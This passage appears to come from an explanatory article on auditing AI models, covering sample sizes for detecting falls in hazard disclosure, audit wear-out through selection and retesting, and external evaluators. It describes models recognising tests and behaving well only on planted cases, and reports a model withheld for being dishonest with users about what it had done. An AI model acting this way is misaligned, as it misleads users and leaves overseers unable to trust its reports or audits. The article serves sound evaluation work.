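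The critique's other complaint is that the assessment underestimated how often the model recognised that it was being tested. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track this and to set thresholds that block a model from proceeding. This means the hospital's planted cases have to look like ordinary ones. Otherwise, the model could learn to write careful warnings only for the planted cases.

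### How many cases it takes

Suppose the developers compare the hospital's model before and after training. They want an audit that raises a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of a given size 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, the number of hazardous cases needed for each version is about

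n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hazards revealed before and after training, and p̄ is their average. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, p̄ is 0.75, the expression in brackets is about 1.71, and n is 1.71² / 0.1² ≈ 293.

Only harmful proposals count towards n. In the approval example, one proposal in ten is harmful, so physicians would have to review 10n proposals.

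| Fall in hazards revealed | Value lost per decision | Hazardous cases per version | Decisions per version, 10% harmful | Decisions per version, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 0.1 | 1,094 | 10,940 | 2,188 |
| 80% to 70% | 0.2 | 293 | 2,930 | 586 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.8 | 23 | 230 | 46 |

The fall from 80% to 40% in the original example would be easy to catch. A ten-point fall would be much harder to catch, even though it cuts the value of the physician's decisions by two fifths, from 0.5 to 0.3. A department that made 50 such decisions a day would need about two months to test each version.

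Planting extra hazards reduces the work, as the last column shows. But physicians who see a harmful proposal every second time will become more suspicious than they are in ordinary practice, so their approval rates in the audit may look better than the real ones. This matters less for a count of revealed hazards, as long as the model can't tell that the mix has changed.

The formula also treats every case as independent, which isn't true if a few physicians review them all. The usual correction multiplies n by

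1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of hazardous cases each physician reviews, and ρ measures how alike one physician's results are. If each physician reviews 30 and ρ is 0.05, the 293 cases become about 718, which takes 24 physicians for each version.

Sometimes developers only need to confirm that the model is above the break-even point, where explanations reveal 55% of hazards. They can do this by testing one version against that figure. If the true share is 70%, about 83 hazardous cases give the same power. This test would show whether following the explanations was still better than rejecting every proposal, but not whether training had made them worse.

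### How the audit wears out

An audit can lose its value even if its results are never used as a reward. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the model, each of which actually reveals 70% of hazards, then audit them all and release the one with the best result. If each audit includes 293 hazardous cases, luck alone will make the best version appear to reveal about 75%. With 23 cases, it will appear to reveal about 87%.

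This is regressional Goodhart, and testing the winner on fresh cases would correct it. Selection also favours versions that score well because of flaws in what the audit measures. If the hazards in the audit are mostly drug reactions, the winning version may be one that warns of drug reactions and neglects other dangers, and fresh cases of the same kind wouldn't expose that.

Choosing among models by their audit results is thus a weak form of training on the audit, because little information passes from the audit to the model. Picking one version out of 20 is a single choice, whereas the training run used 128,000 scores. But the choices accumulate, and developers also respond to what an audit finds. If they see that the model missed hazards in elderly patients, they will add training data about elderly patients, and the model will be partly prepared for the next audit.

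A rule that a model must pass an audit before release can fail simply because the audit is repeated. An audit with 80% power to detect a ten-point fall will miss a fall of that size 20% of the time. If the developers respond to each failure with a small change that doesn't help and retest on new cases, the chance that at least one of five equally bad versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

A similar choice arose in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it proved more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. For example, it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* on his blog, thezvi, adds that OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base. Stopping the release was a good use of the tests. But if developers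 keep adjusting the training until a successor passes the same tests, a pass will mean less than it would have the first time.

To slow an audit's loss of reliability from repeated use, developers can use one audit for routine choices and keep another sealed until a final decision. They can also limit the number of attempts in advance, record every use, and have the auditors report only whether the model passed. That last measure withholds the failed cases, which developers need to fix the model. Adding new cases is the most reliable remedy, but each new set needs another 293 hazards per version to detect a ten-point fall.

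Publishing a test has a similar trade-off. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to their system cards, so that outsiders can track changes over time and other developers can report comparable figures. But anyone can also train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Some of OpenAI's tests use private or restricted data, so they are harder for outsiders to repeat but will probably stay useful for longer.

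Outside auditors can hold the sealed tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected training data and to versions of models saved during training. It will publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Such an audit examines the reward itself, so it could find that a comprehension test favours persuasion before this is evident from any score.

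OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.
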